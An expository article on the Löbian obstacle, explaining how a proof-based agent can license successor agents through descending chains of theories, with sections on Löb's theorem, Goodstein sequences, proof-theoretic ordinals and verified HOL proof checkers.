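# Chains of ever weaker theories as a basis for trusting a successor agent

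## How an agent that acts on proofs licenses a successor

A proof-based agent is an idealised agent that takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is acceptable. Before it builds a second proof-based agent, or replaces its own program with a better one, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that it can't do this when both agents use the same axioms, unless those axioms contradict each other. One family of proposed remedies gives each generation of agents its own axioms, forming a chain of axiom systems in which each proves something about the reliability of the next. It is still an open question how much reliability such a chain can pass on, and for how long.

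Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in October 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" when each can approve the construction of another much like itself. The prospect of machines that improve themselves motivated the work. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in its *New report* (2015), treat the first agent's reasoning about its later versions as one part of keeping such a process in line with human interests. In programming-language research, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* also defends the demand for proofs. It proposes that programs able to modify themselves should supply a proof with each modification, and cites progress in software verification and large language models as the reason to try again.

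### The agent and its rule for acting

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal, a set of possible actions and a set of axioms to reason from. It also has a default outcome, which is what happens if the agent does nothing and which its designers assume is harmless. The agent performs an action b only if it has proved that if it performs b, either the goal comes about or the default stays in place.

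Suppose such an agent controls two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. It earns $20 if it writes two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, earns $0 if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1,000 if it writes anything else. The agent can prove from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so it may write 2 and 6. It will find no such proof for 3 and 5, whose product is 15, as long as its axioms are true. If it finds no proof for any pair, it leaves the registers alone. This rule is very cautious, because the agent never weighs a chance of $20 against a risk of $1,000 and would turn down gambles that most people would accept.

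The clause about the default matters when a successor acts in the agent's place. An agent acting for itself seems not to need the clause here, since it could demand a proof that it will get the $20. But a parent can rarely prove that its successor will find the answer, and can at most hope to prove that the successor will not write a wrong one.

### The step that needs trust

Suppose the parent considers building a successor with the same goal and a better search method, and letting it control the registers. Building the successor is an action, so the same rule applies. The parent could work through the successor's whole computation in advance to see which numbers it produces, but then it would not need the successor.

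The case of interest is a successor whose actions the parent cannot foresee. The engineers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves, but they could justify the general belief that its moves would tend towards winning, based on how it searched the tree of possible games. The article *Vingean reflection* uses its title as the name for reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict. The formal work captures this by restricting the form of the statements the parent can use. The parent may prove things about "every action the successor performs", but may not rely on a premise such as "the successor will write 2 and 6".

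Call an action b *safe* if performing it leads to the goal or leaves the default in place. The parent then reasons as follows.

1. The successor's program releases an action only on finding a proof. So for every action b, if the successor performs b, then the successor's axioms prove that b is safe.
2. For every action b, if the successor's axioms prove that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So every action that the successor performs is safe.
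4. If the successor performs no action, the default stays in place.
5. So building the successor leads to the goal or leaves the default in place, as the parent's rule requires.

Steps 1 and 4 are facts about a program, which the parent can establish by reading the code. Steps 3 and 5 are elementary logic. Step 2 is a different kind of claim, because it covers a whole class of sentences and takes each one to be true if certain axioms prove it. In the register example, the claim is that for all numbers x and y, if the successor's axioms prove that x and y have sum 8 and product 12, then they do have that sum and product.

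Step 2 is an instance of the *soundness schema*. For a set of axioms T, the schema consists of all sentences of the form

"for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)",

one for each formula φ. Logicians call it uniform reflection. The variable x is there because of the unforeseen actions: the parent needs a single statement that covers them all. If one set of axioms proves every instance of the schema for another, the first *fully trusts* the second. *Full trust* extends to every formula a narrower notion that appears in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), where one proof system trusts another about a single statement if it proves "if the other system proves this, then it is true".

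The parent doesn't have to take anything on trust when it can see the particular proof. Suppose the successor prints out its proof that writing 2 and 6 is safe, and waits. The parent checks that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. If it also accepts the axioms, it now has its own proof that writing 2 and 6 is safe.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes an agent that must see a proof of a sentence before it can accept the sentence. The agent programs an assistant to prove theorems from the agent's own axioms and report success. A report establishes only that a sentence has a proof, and the agent is not licensed to infer the sentence from that. It must get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, when a short argument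 shows that a proof exists but the proof is too long for any machine to write down. A parent deciding whether to license a successor that acts on its own cannot check the successor's proofs, because the successor has not yet found any.

### Theories, provability and truth

Löb's theorem is about *theories*. A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by logic. Every theory considered from here on includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that words like "all" and "some" range over numbers and not over sets of numbers. PA has a few axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number.

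PA can describe proofs because numbers can encode texts, much as a computer file is one long number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so for each theory T there is an arithmetical formula that holds of p and x exactly when p encodes a proof in T of the sentence with code x. The *provability predicate* of T is the formula "some p encodes a proof in T of the sentence with code x". A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence that no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1. An agent needs its theory to be at least consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including that writing 3 and 5 is safe.

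A theory is *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true of them. The single sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of a theory T, but soundness has to be stated as a schema, with one instance for each formula. This is because of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

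Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which follows from Löb's theorem, as shown below, states that a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency. PA therefore does not prove Con(PA), so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

A false axiom can go undetected because axioms do not uniquely determine the numbers. A *model* of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The *standard model* is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has *nonstandard models*, which contain all the ordinary numbers followed by elements larger than all of them. In a model of PA plus "PA is inconsistent", one of these larger elements satisfies the formula "encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Nobody could write out this "proof", since no ordinary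 number encodes it. An agent with this theory would never catch itself in a contradiction, but it would prove that a program searching for contradictions in PA will eventually find one and halt, when in fact the program will run forever.

### Goals and their quantifiers

Whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence depends on the sentence's form. Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by the quantifiers ("some" and "all") that come before a part a program can check. The same classification applies to goals if a program can work out from the agent's model of the world what happens on any given day.

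| Class | Form | A goal of that form |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | for some n, … | On some day the letter arrives. |
| Π1 | for all n, … | On every day the dam holds. |
| Σ2 | for some m, for all n, … | There is a day after which the fever never returns. |
| Π2 | for all m, for some n, … | After every day there comes a later day on which the ferry calls. |

A deadline takes a goal out of the table altogether. Whether the letter arrives within thirty days is a matter for thirty checks.

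PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If the letter arrives on day 40, for example, a calculation for day 40 proves that it arrives. For the same reason, PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, since a single day on which the dam breaks is a counterexample. A consistent theory therefore never proves a false Π1 sentence. If it proved that the dam always holds, and the dam broke on day 500, it would also prove that the dam broke and so contradict itself.

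A consistent theory can, however, prove false Σ1 sentences. "PA is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence because it asserts that some number encodes a certain proof, and the theory in the last example proves it although it is false. A consistent theory may likewise prove that the letter will arrive when it never does. In models of such a theory, the day of arrival is a nonstandard element that comes after every actual day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's theorems calls theories that prove no false Σ1 sentence *1-consistent*. For Σ2 and Π2 goals, no single day's record can confirm or refute that the goal is met. A week without fever does not show that the fever is gone for good, and a week without a ferry does not show that the service has ended.

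A parent that can prove only that its successor's theory T is consistent has some basis for trusting the successor if the goal is to keep a dam standing, but much less if the goal is to have a letter delivered.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's answer, three years later, contained a more general theorem, which he credited to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin himself.

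The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. The proof below follows the sketch in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". Three facts about □ do most of the work:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves: if □(A → B), then □A → □B.
- (c) T proves: □A → □□A.

The other ingredient is Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence B such that T proves "B holds if and only if the code of B has the property". The property used here is "if T proves the sentence with this code, then A".

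Suppose, then, that T proves □A → A. T also proves each of these lines:

1. B ↔ (□B → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □B → □(□B → A), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 2 by (b).
4. □B → □□B, by (c).
5. □B → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → A, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. B, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □B, from line 7 by (a).
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

The supposition enters only at line 6, and nothing in the proof depends on what A is about.

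Now let A be 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T), because T proves that 0 = 1 is false. If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second theorem. Since the same sentence is an instance of the soundness schema for T, a consistent T cannot prove every instance of that schema, as full self-trust would require.

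The failure is general because Löb's theorem applies to every sentence A. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes, a theory can prove "if I prove A, then A" only when it already proves A. This doesn't help the parent agent, which wanted a successor to settle cases it had not settled itself.

The problem arises even in the register example, where the condition can be checked with a pocket calculator. Suppose the parent and successor share the theory T. Step 2 of the parent's argument covers all pairs of numbers, so it implies "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". T refutes 3 × 5 = 12, so with step 2 it could prove that T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12. Since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, T would thus have proved its own consistency. In a case this simple, the parent can avoid the problem by building a successor that multiplies the two numbers before writing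 them, and verifying that program directly. This workaround is not available when only a proof can establish the goal.

### A looser rule for acting

Weaver considers changing the agent's rule so that it can act after proving either "b is safe" or "T proves that b is safe", on the view that the two are equally good reasons. This change handles the assistant who reports a proof and the proof too long to write down, but it fails when provability occurs inside a larger sentence. For example, an agent might prove "either A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either half by itself. Each half ought to license the action, but the new rule doesn't let the agent act because it requires a proof of one of them.

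Quantifiers cause the same difficulty, and they appear throughout the successor problem. Step 1 gives the parent "for every b, if the successor performs b, then T proves that b is safe", but the loosened rule requires T to prove the general statement "every action the successor performs is safe". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, this theory proves A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory does. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves "for every n, T proves A(n)" by considering two cases. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T had the proposed property, it would therefore also prove "for every n, A(n)", which is Con(T), and a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

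A cruder repair would have the agent delete every "T proves" from a theorem and act on what remains. This can turn a true theorem into a false statement. For example, PA proves the sentence "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting both instances of "PA proves" from that sentence leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which implies that PA is inconsistent.

Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", to the language. From A one may infer that A is assertible, but the axioms do not include the reverse inference. Sentences containing the predicate also need not obey the law of excluded middle, which says that either a sentence or its negation holds. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. If the original axioms are true, it never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. This helps, but does not supply step 2 as it stands.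 The parent learns that the successor's conclusions are assertible, and its designers must have decided beforehand that assertibility is reason enough to act.

The work on chains keeps the rule for acting and changes the successor's theory. Löb's theorem also limits which theory the successor can have. Suppose the parent reasons in T and the successor in a stronger theory, T with some extra axioms. T can prove that the stronger theory proves everything T proves. If the parent fully trusted the stronger theory, it could go from "T proves A" to "the stronger theory proves A" and from there to A. It would then fully trust T, its own theory, which is impossible if T is consistent. The argument works for any successor theory that T can prove to include T, so a parent can fully trust its successor only if the successor has a different theory, one that the parent cannot prove to include its own.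 An agent therefore seems able to license only successors whose theories are weaker than its own, and a line of successors would lose strength with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

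## A finite chain in which every successor reasons in a weaker theory

Designers can accept the Löbian obstacle and plan for it by giving the first agent a stronger theory than it needs. Each agent then builds a successor that reasons in a slightly weaker theory.

### Building the theories upward

The construction starts from a sound base theory T, such as PA. The theory T+1 is T plus every instance of the soundness schema for T. The theory T+2 is T+1 plus every instance of the soundness schema for T+1, and so on for each finite n.

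If T is sound, so are all the others. T+1 adds axioms to T stating that whatever T proves is true. Since T is sound, these axioms are true, so T+1 has only true axioms and proves only true sentences. The same argument applies to T+2 and each later theory. Each theory is also strictly stronger than the one before it. For example, T+1 proves Con(T), which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

Alan Turing introduced series of this kind in 1939. The motive, as Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, is that anyone who accepts the axioms of T has a principled reason to add the statement that T is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. Solomon Feferman later replaced the consistency statements with the soundness schema. Turing and Feferman both wanted to know how many new theorems they could prove by moving up the series. A line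 of agents moves down the same series, with each successor reasoning in a weaker theory than its predecessor.

### An agent that starts at T+3

Suppose the first agent reasons in T+3 and considers a successor that reasons in T+2. The difficult step in its argument, that whatever T+2 proves about safety is true, is an axiom of T+3, so the agent may build the successor. T+3 also contains the soundness schemas for T+1 and T, so the agent could choose a successor that reasons in either of those theories instead. It cannot approve a successor that reasons in T+3, because of Löb's theorem, or in T+4, which provably includes T+3.

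The first agent doesn't have to examine its successor's own successors separately, because it already trusts proofs in T+2 that an action is safe. Building another agent is such an action, and the agent at T+2 performs it only after proving in T+2 that it is safe.

The agent at T+2 can license successors at T+1 or T, and the agent at T+1 can license one at T. A chain that starts at T+3 therefore has at most four agents. If the agent at T+3 chooses a successor at T, the chain has only two.

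The last agent, at T, can still act on its own proofs, check proofs that other machines produce, and build programs it can verify directly. If T is PA, it can also license a successor that uses only a fixed finite number of PA's axioms, because PA proves the soundness schema for every such theory. But it cannot license a successor that acts on whatever T proves, even an exact copy of itself. If its hardware is wearing out and only a copy could finish the job, it will leave the job unfinished and the default in place.

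The designers could start at T+1,000,000 instead, which might be enough in practice, but each generation would still use up at least one step.

### Starting from an infinite stage

One might try to avoid the countdown by starting above all the finite stages. *Ordinals* extend counting past the finite numbers. They begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the first ordinal greater than every finite number. The sequence continues with ω+1, ω+2 and so on, later reaching ω·2, ω² and ω^ω, and then ever taller towers of ω's. The first ordinal above all the finite towers is ε₀, the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α.

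T+ω has all the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and so on. T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω. The construction continues in the same way through the later ordinals, and any stage without an immediate predecessor has all the axioms of the earlier stages.

An agent at T+ω fully trusts T+n for every finite n, because the soundness schema for T+n is among the axioms of T+(n+1). It cannot fully trust T+ω itself, so its successor must reason in T+n for some finite n, however large. The chain from that successor onward is finite, as before.

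An agent at T+(ω+1) can prove, as a single statement, that T+n is sound for every finite n. It can therefore build a successor that sets its own n when it is switched on, say by reading a number from a dial. Postponing the choice of n in this way does not help, because the number on the dial will still be finite.

Starting at a larger ordinal allows more postponements, but only finitely many along any one line. An agent at T+α can license a successor at T+β only if β is smaller than α, so the ordinals fall with every generation. They cannot fall forever, because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and an endlessly falling sequence would have none. So every such line of agents ends. If a line starts at an infinite ordinal, its length has no fixed limit, because the first finite ordinal it reaches can be any natural number.

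Infinite stages also bring a problem, because a program that lists the axioms of T+α must represent α and the ordinals below it, and two representations of the same ordinal can yield theories with different theorems. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives new proofs of an extreme case: for every true sentence of arithmetic, some representation of some ordinal leads from PA to a theory that proves it. The paper also shows that a representation of ω+1 is enough for any true Π2 sentence.

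This doesn't let designers safely give the first agent unlimited strength. One of their proofs starts with a sentence φ and constructs a computable ordering that has no infinite descents exactly when φ is true. The theory built along this ordering proves φ whether or not φ is true, so the theory is unsound if φ is false. Designers who don't know whether φ is true therefore don't know whether to give the theory to an agent. Turing had noticed the same problem with his own earlier theorem for Π1 sentences, and called that theorem "of no value" in a passage that Walsh quotes. Logicians avoid such constructions by fixing a standard notation in advance, but Walsh points out that nobody has precisely defined which notations count as natural.

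### What a successor can no longer prove

The agents also lose some theorems at every step of a descent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give Goodstein sequences as an example in their draft without checking the claim, but the literature on mathematical logic confirms it.

*Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) defines the sequences as follows. Write a starting number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents the same way, and their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 the same way, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue with larger and larger bases. The sequence ends if it reaches 0.

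Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Base replaced by ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence does reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than a hundred million digits.

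Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends. Replacing the base with ω, as in the last column of the table, turns each number into an ordinal below ε₀. Changing the base from 3 to 4 makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 then makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore fall at every step, and since they cannot fall forever, the sequence must reach 0.

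PA can prove separately for each starting number that the sequence ends. A sequence ends when some term is 0, so each of these statements is a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence.

PA also proves the sentence "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends". The proof uses ordinals, because an argument from the calculation alone would first require PA to prove that every calculation finishes. Each starting number corresponds to an ordinal below some finite tower of ω's, and for a tower of any given height PA can prove that no computable sequence of ordinals below it decreases forever. The proofs for different heights follow one recipe. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) describes such a recipe in a closely related setting, where a single simple function takes the height and outputs the proof. PA can verify that a recipe of this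 kind works for every height.

PA nevertheless does not prove the general statement "for every m, the sequence from m ends". Freund's lecture notes *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) trace the difficulty to the formulas used in PA's induction axioms. Taller towers require more complex formulas, so PA cannot combine the separate proofs into one finite proof that covers every height.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove by any other method that all Goodstein sequences end. Rathjen gives a more elementary argument. He shows how to turn any suitably simple computable infinite descent below ε₀ into a Goodstein sequence that never reaches 0. This construction can be carried out in PA, so if PA proved that all Goodstein sequences end, it would also prove that there are no such descents. Gerhard Gentzen had shown in the 1930s that if there are no such descents, PA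 is consistent. PA would therefore prove Con(PA), which is impossible if PA is consistent.

PA+1 proves the general statement that every sequence ends from two premises. The first is one of its axioms, "for every m, if PA proves that the sequence from m ends, then that sequence ends". The second is "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends", which PA, and therefore PA+1, proves.

The axiom that matters here is about soundness, since adding only Con(PA) to PA would not be enough. The statement that all Goodstein sequences end is a Π2 sentence, and according to *Pi^0_1 ordinal analysis beyond first order arithmetic* (2012), PA with Con(PA) has the same strength as PA, as measured by Π2 sentences. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) shows how much soundness is needed for a slightly broader theorem, which lets the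 bases grow by any rule from a large class of simple computable functions. Over PA, this theorem is equivalent to the statement that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence.

This can determine whether an agent may take an action. Suppose a machine accepts any number a customer enters, runs the Goodstein sequence from it, and releases the customer's deposit when the sequence reaches 0. The agent may open the machine to the public only after proving that every deposit will eventually be returned. An agent at PA+1 can prove this, so it may open the machine. Its successor at PA can approve a customer who wants to enter 4, or any other particular number, but it can never approve opening the machine to the public.

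### Measuring the loss at every step

Goodstein's theorem separates PA from PA+1 but not PA+1 from PA+2, since both prove it. A theory's *proof-theoretic ordinal* is a measure that works for every step. It is most commonly defined as the least upper bound of the ordinals that the theory can prove have no infinite descent, with each ordinal represented by a simple computable ordering. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) gives ε₀ as PA's value. PA can rule out infinite descents below each finite tower of ω's, and ε₀ is the first ordinal above all those towers.

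This definition needs a small adjustment for PA, because PA's variables range over numbers and cannot refer to arbitrary descents. Logicians add a symbol X that stands for an unspecified set of numbers, and let the induction axioms and the soundness schema apply to formulas containing X.

As *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) recounts, Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved that adding the soundness schema for PA to PA has exactly the same effect as adding induction along the ordinals up to ε₀. PA+1 can therefore start from ε₀, where PA's own methods fail, and build new towers on top of it that lead to ε₁, the next ordinal after ε₀ for which ω^α = α. Another round leads to ε₂.

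Ulf Schmerl found the general pattern. In the form that Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, give his theorem, α rounds of the full schema over PA prove the same Π2 sentences as ε_α rounds of a schema restricted to Π2 formulas over a much weaker theory. The same holds for Π1, Π3 and so on. *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019) likewise gives ε_α as the proof-theoretic ordinal after α rounds. For the line of agents that starts at PA+3, this gives:

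| Agent's theory | Proof-theoretic ordinal | Theories in the series it fully trusts |
|---|---|---|
| PA+3 | ε₃ | PA+2, PA+1, PA |
| PA+2 | ε₂ | PA+1, PA |
| PA+1 | ε₁ | PA |
| PA | ε₀ | none |

Each step down is large on this scale. The ordinals between ε₀ and ε₁ include ε₀+1, ε₀·2, ε₀² and every finite tower of ε₀'s. However, no agent in the line reasons in a theory weaker than the base theory T. If the designers choose standard set theory as T, every agent can prove Goodstein's theorem and open the machine. The agents then lose only theorems that set theory cannot prove. They lose Con(T+2) in the step from T+3 to T+2, and they lose the consistency of set theory itself only in the last step, from T+1 to T.

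### Accepting every case but not the general statement

Weaver objects to the idea of a reasoner who accepts every instance of a statement but not the general statement. An agent reasoning in PA does this with Goodstein sequences. For any given number, it can prove that the sequence starting there ends, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every number. It seems arbitrary for the agent to keep treating the claim that all Goodstein sequences end as undecided.

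People who use PA generally believe that its theorems are true, so they would conclude at once that every Goodstein sequence ends. The agent cannot draw this conclusion because PA has no axiom stating that its own theorems are true.

The objection fairly describes what is odd about PA as a model of a reasoner, but strengthening the theory does not remove the oddity. Letting the agent draw the conclusion, here and in all similar cases, amounts to giving it the axioms of PA+1. The agent then has the same problem with Con(PA+1), which it cannot prove although it can prove every instance, "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in PA+1".

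### Counting layers of provability

One way to try to avoid the descent is to give every generation the same theory T and an even looser rule for acting than the one Weaver considers. An agent may act if T proves that the action is safe, or proves that T proves that it is safe, and so on to any depth.

Write □ for "T proves that", and □ᵏ for k of these in a row. Let A(b) be the statement

"for some k, □ᵏ(b is safe)",

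where k = 0 means simply that b is safe. The new rule lets an agent perform b once it has proved A(b).

If a successor follows this rule, the parent knows that T proves A(b) for every action b the successor performs. The parent needs to infer A(b) itself from this. That would be easy if the successor had to state the number of layers. If T proves □⁵(b is safe), for instance, then □⁶(b is safe) holds, and so does A(b). But A(b) asserts only that some k exists, and T might prove this without proving it for any particular k, even if no such k exists. To rule this out, the parent would have to trust T about A(b).

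By Löb's theorem, if T proved "if T proves A(b), then A(b)" for every action b, it would prove A(b) for every action b. The rule would then permit the agent to write 3 and 5 in the registers, which would be disastrous.

Fixing the number of layers in the rule makes the chain descend again. If a successor may act on a proof of □⁵(b is safe), the parent can conclude only □⁶(b is safe), so the parent's rule has to allow one more layer than the successor's. The number of layers allowed falls by one with each generation, much as the theories got weaker.

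Another version of the idea avoids counting. It calls an action *acceptable* if the action is safe or T proves that it is acceptable. The definition refers to itself, but Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a formula that behaves this way. The parent can now infer that an action is acceptable whenever T proves that it is, because this follows from the definition. But T can also prove, for every action, that if T proves the action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable. An agent with this rule would be free to write 3 and 5 and lose the $1,000.

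## Proof checkers verified from inside a stronger logic

Programmers have carried out steps of this descent in working software. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. When people verify a checker, the checker corresponds to the successor, and the logic used for the verification corresponds to the parent's theory. They have two claims to prove, first that the code accepts only proofs that obey the rules of the checker's logic, and second that this logic is trustworthy, or at least consistent. A consistent logic can prove the first claim about a checker for that same logic, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

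### Harrison's two consistency proofs

HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic (HOL), in which variables can range over functions and sets as well as numbers. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, can create an object of the type "theorem". If the kernel is correct, a mistake elsewhere in the program may stop a user from finding a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Harrison's 2006 paper *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* set out to verify the kernel using HOL Light itself.

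Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, Harrison used two variants that each differ from HOL by one axiom. HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model. HOL sorts its objects into types, starting with the two truth values and a type of "individuals". For any two types, there is also a type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, a model needs only one. Every basic or function type is then finite, and the whole collection fits inside the natural numbers, which full HOL provides.

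With the axiom of infinity, the model must contain the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these. Axiom I provides one by asserting that some set is larger than the natural numbers and larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists, so few mathematicians would object to Axiom I.

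The result about the weaker logic is useful even though people use the full one. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved the renaming of variables. For example, a function might take a truth value called x, ignore it, and return a different variable, also called x, of unspecified type. If the user sets that type to "truth value", a program that fails to rename one of the variables will treat them as the same, and the function will return its own input. Bugs of this kind lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a consistency proof for the weaker logic would expose them.

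Harrison's proofs cover a model of the code that he wrote by hand and leave out the kernel's rules for defining new constants and types. The model also ignores some features of OCaml, including one that lets a program alter text inside a finished theorem. Because HOL Light checked the proofs of its own correctness, a bug in it could have let a faulty proof through. Harrison thinks this unlikely, and points out that a differently built checker, Isabelle/HOL, can check the same proofs.

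### From the rules to the machine code

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the missing rules for definitions. They worked in HOL4, another checker for HOL. Instead of adding an axiom to the logic, they wrote their assumptions about sets into the theorems that needed them:

| What they proved | What it assumes about sets | Can HOL prove the assumption? |
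|---|---|---|
| Whatever the rules derive is true in every model of the axioms | Some universe of sets obeys Zermelo's axioms, apart from infinity | Yes |
| HOL without infinity is consistent | The same | Yes |
| Full HOL is consistent | The same, and this universe has an infinite set in it | Not if HOL is consistent |
| The kernel's code produces only theorems that the rules derive | Nothing | No assumption needed |

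HOL can prove the assumption in the first row because natural numbers can serve as the sets. The members of a number are the positions of the 1s in its binary form, so 5, or 101, has the members 0 and 2. This universe cannot provide a model of full HOL because all its sets are finite.

Kumar and his co-authors call the first result soundness, but it is weaker than the soundness defined earlier. The result would hold even if the axioms of HOL contradicted each other, because every sentence counts as true in all models of the axioms when there are no such models. Proving consistency also requires proving that a model exists.

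The last row of the table concerns code in CakeML, a programming language whose behaviour is precisely defined in HOL. The team wrote the kernel as functions in HOL and proved that these follow the rules. A program then translated each function into CakeML and proved that the translation behaves the same way.

Candle extends the guarantee from the kernel to a complete interactive prover modelled on HOL Light. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) prove in *Candle* that every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, by Abrahamsson and Myreen, adds faster computation to the kernel and extends the proof to cover it. These proofs show that the code is correct relative to a logic. HOL4 and Candle implement the same logic, so HOL4 cannot also prove, without a further assumption, that this logic is consistent. If it were inconsistent,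 Candle could derive 0 = 1 by applying its rules correctly.

A checker with a weaker logic avoids this limit. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis used HOL4 to verify Milawa, a prover for a first-order logic, down to its machine code. They proved that Milawa prints only sentences that are true according to the semantics of its logic. As Kumar and colleagues note, HOL is strong enough to prove this without any added assumption about sets. The proof covers both the code and the logic, so it completes one step from a stronger theory to a weaker one.

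### Turning a proof into the statement proved

Before a parent agent can act on a sentence, it has to conclude the sentence itself, in its own language. Knowing that the sentence is true in some model is not enough. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built software for HOL4 that supplies the step from truth in a model to the sentence itself.

The software works with two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is a formal description of that logic, whose sentences are data. Let φ be the statement "for every t, 0 is not t + 1". The software derives φ in outer HOL as follows.

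1. Suppose inner HOL proves the sentence that expresses φ.
2. By the earlier theorem about the rules, that sentence is true in every model of inner HOL's axioms.
3. An assumption about large sets supplies one such model, and the software arranges for its numbers and operations to be exact copies of the outer ones.
4. The software proves that the sentence is true in this model exactly when φ holds.
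5. So φ holds.

In step 4, φ appears both as data and as a statement, so no single theorem can cover every φ. The software breaks φ into its parts and generates a separate proof for each φ. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method to statements with a number variable, which yields the instances of the soundness schema. Given the assumption about large sets, outer HOL can prove, for any arithmetic statement, that the statement is true if inner HOL proves it. Outer HOL therefore also proves that inner HOL is consistent.

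The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller ones. Any smaller set has fewer subsets than this, and combining fewer than this many smaller sets never yields a set this large. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the assumption as a simpler axiom than the one Kumar had used before. The assumption is also much stronger than Harrison's axiom I. An inaccessible cardinal provides a model of standard set theory, so standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a weaker assumption would provide a model of HOL, but they prefer one that set theorists have studied at length.

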